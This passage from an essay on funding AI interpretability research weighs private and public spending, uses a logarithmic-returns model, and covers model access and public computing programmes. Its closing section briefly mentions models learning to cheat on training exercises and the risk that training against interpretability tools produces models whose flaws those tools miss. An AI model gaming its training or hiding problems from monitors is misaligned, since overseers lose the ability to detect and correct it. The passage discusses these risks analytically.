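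Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own interpretability teams, and all three have published research from them. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what the teams cost. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's share prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If 1% of that went to interpretability, Anthropic would have spent $59 million on computing for it in six months, more than the whole sum for AI Forge. At 0.1%, it would have spent $6 million. Both percentages are guesses, and the amounts exclude salaries.

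The claim that private funders neglect interpretability research is doubtful for tools that explain commercial language models, but stronger for research that nobody can sell, such as Rudin's short rule lists for courts. A public grant can also require publication, whereas a company may keep its best findings to itself or drop a line of research that stops looking profitable.

### An example with logarithms

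Even if companies pay for both kinds of research, an extra dollar may achieve more in the smaller field. The first few projects in a new field are usually the most promising, and later ones add less. In a common model of this, progress grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of progress.

Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* put the capital spending of the four companies at up to $725 billion for 2026. Suppose that all of it counts as spending on capability, and that the world spends $0.2 billion a year on interpretability (an invented figure). A government has $0.7 billion to add to one or the other. The logarithm of total spending then rises by

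$$\ln\frac{725.7}{725} \approx 0.00097 \quad\text{for capability, or}\quad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.50 \quad\text{for interpretability.}$$

One unit on this scale is a 2.7-fold increase in spending. The two choices would tie only if a unit of capability mattered about 1,560 times as much as a unit of interpretability.

At exactly that ratio, though, the government would do better to split the money, giving about $265 million to interpretability and the rest to capability. Under these assumptions, funding interpretability alone is best only if capability matters less than about 810 times as much as interpretability, and funding capability alone is best only if it matters more than about 3,600 times as much.

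Private spending is still rising, which pushes the ratio up. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives a newer total of up to $740 billion for 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. At that level of spending, the choices would tie at a ratio of about 2,500.

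### What the example leaves out

The figure of 1,560 is much less solid than it looks, because capital spending is not research spending. Much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve customers. Anthropic's bill for training, research and internal use is a better guide, at nearly $12 billion a year. (It can't simply be added to the $725 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, so the two figures overlap.)

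The invented figure of $0.2 billion for interpretability may also be too low, because one start-up has raised about that much in under two years. The table shows how many times more important capability would have to be than interpretability under other assumptions. The middle row shows the result if five companies each spent about as much on research as Anthropic does.

| Private spending on capability | If interpretability gets $0.2 billion | If interpretability gets $1 billion |
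|---|---|---|
| $725 billion | 1,560 | 550 |
| $59 billion | 130 | 45 |
| $12 billion | 26 | 9 |

The smaller field comes out ahead in every row if a unit of each matters equally. But a government could reasonably think that capability matters ten times as much, which would reverse the result in the bottom right cell.

A small field also can't absorb so much money at once. Going from $0.2 billion to $0.9 billion would require about 4.5 times as many researchers. If the number of qualified researchers grew by 50% a year, reaching that level would take nearly four years. Until then, much of the money would raise salaries or draw people away from companies without adding much research. A sum like AI Forge's avoids most of this problem. Adding $40 million to the $0.2 billion would give 12% of the gain from the full increase for 6% of the money.

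The least realistic assumption is that all capability research can be counted together. A university grant for a new learning method pays for something different from a few more hours of spending on data centres. If a $0.7 billion programme found a method that made the whole $725 billion 0.1% more effective, it would add slightly more capability than spending the same sum on data centres. A small field within capability research, such as neuro-symbolic AI, might also have only $0.2 billion to start with, and would then gain the same 1.50.

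Assuming logarithmic returns favours small fields, whatever they study, and gives the same advantage to a field that investors have overlooked as to one they have good reason to avoid. Taken literally, the assumption makes the first dollar spent on a subject that nobody studies infinitely valuable, even if the subject is not worth studying. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who think mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing, would accept that the field is small but give progress in it very little weight.

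The example also assumes that capability is equally useful wherever it is developed. A country without a frontier laboratory may care more about domestic capability because it wants to be independent of foreign suppliers. Suppose its companies spend $0.1 billion a year on general-purpose models. Adding $0.7 billion raises the logarithm of spending by 2.08, so capability is the better use of the money even if capability and interpretability matter equally. This compares domestic capability with worldwide interpretability. The comparison is fair if interpretability findings are published, because any country can then use them, whereas a foreign supplier can withdraw a model. But the logarithm assigns a large benefit to the first dollars spent, however poor the resulting model is. If hospitals and ministries still prefer the foreign model, the country has gained little independence.

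### Access to the models

Money for interpretability is of limited use to researchers who cannot look inside a large model. Such models often have more than 100 billion weights, as NSF noted when it announced the National Deep Inference Fabric to help academics study them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and recording its activity takes more space. The Fabric runs on DeltaAI, a publicly funded computing cluster, so public money gave university groups access to large models that they could not easily have arranged themselves.

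Academics can study open models from the inside, but they need the developer's agreement to study closed ones this way. In early 2025, Bau and colleagues counted Meta as the only American company that released large models openly.

OpenAI made agreements of this kind with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce in November 2026, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Depending on the project, these outside organisations, none of which is a university, can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

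The access is also limited. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six has four months, and it may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships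 over time.

A university might make more progress through AI Forge, which promises its teams frontier-scale computers and models. But this may not include access to the models' weights or internal activity, and a team working on the first interpretability challenge would need at least one of these. If the companies in the programme agree to provide this access, it could help researchers more than the $40 million, because few universities could negotiate it alone.

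Governments can also get access without a research budget. OpenAI says its new programme is partly a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Because the accord is voluntary, OpenAI decides how much outsiders see.

### Public computers

Computing time is the most flexible resource a research agency can provide. The same processors can train a stronger model one week and record the internal activity of an existing model the next, so the rules for allocating them matter as much as how many there are.

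The National AI Research Resource pilot began in 2024 with $30 million of federal money. The Center for AI Policy lists contributions of $20 million from Microsoft, $30 million from Nvidia and up to $1 million from OpenAI, mostly in computing and credits. Together, the companies contributed about $1.70 for each federal dollar. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's first priorities, along with health and the environment. Interpretability teams could therefore apply, but they had to compete with medical and climate researchers for computing time.

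NSF has since expanded this kind of support. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports that it is setting up a centre to widen researchers' access to computing power. NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, about $10 million each. It will pay mainly for coordination, technical staff and teaching, while states, universities, charities and companies help supply the machines. The hubs are meant for using AI in science, but an interpretability group at a member university could also benefit.

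The largest private contribution is to the Genesis Mission. In October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The pledge is nearly half the size of the government's own $5 billion, and public money seems to have attracted it. The $2.4 billion probably overstates what the companies are giving up, because computing credits usually cost a supplier less than their list price and scientists who learn to use a company's tools may become its customers.

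The pledges are for applying AI to science. If the government persuaded the companies to reserve 5% of the $2.4 billion for interpretability, researchers would get $120 million worth of tools and computing. That is three times the sum listed for AI Forge, and it would cost the research budget almost nothing.

### When interpretability improves capability

Research into how models work may also help people build better ones. By the earlier arithmetic, $0.7 billion of interpretability research would do as much for capability as $0.7 billion of direct capability funding if it made private capability spending only 0.1% more effective. Even a government that cared only about capability might therefore fund some interpretability research.

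Supporters count this as a benefit. Patrick Hsu co-founded the Arc Institute, which developed the biology model Evo 2. He says Goodfire's tools helped his institute extract "novel biological concepts" from the model, and that these concepts are speeding up its discoveries. This is weak evidence of how much the tools contributed, because he doesn't name any of the concepts and his statement appears in Goodfire's own funding announcement, reproduced in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In the same announcement, Goodfire promises customers that they will be able to improve their models' performance.

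Someone who thinks the frontier is already moving too fast would consider the same improvement harmful. Well-documented cases of interpretability results making frontier models more dangerous are hard to find. But Goodfire's work for OpenAI could plausibly make models both better behaved and more capable. Its researchers will examine models during training and help debug the runs. If they find that a model is learning to cheat on its exercises, OpenAI can correct it.

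Amodei has warned against training models on the output of interpretability tools. Monitoring a training run differs from training on the results, but if OpenAI repeatedly adjusts its training until Goodfire's tools stop finding problems, it could end up with a model whose remaining problems are the ones those tools miss. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, yet its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A publicly funded group could develop separate tools and withhold them from developers until a model was finished, which would be difficult for a company that depends on selling tools to those developers.
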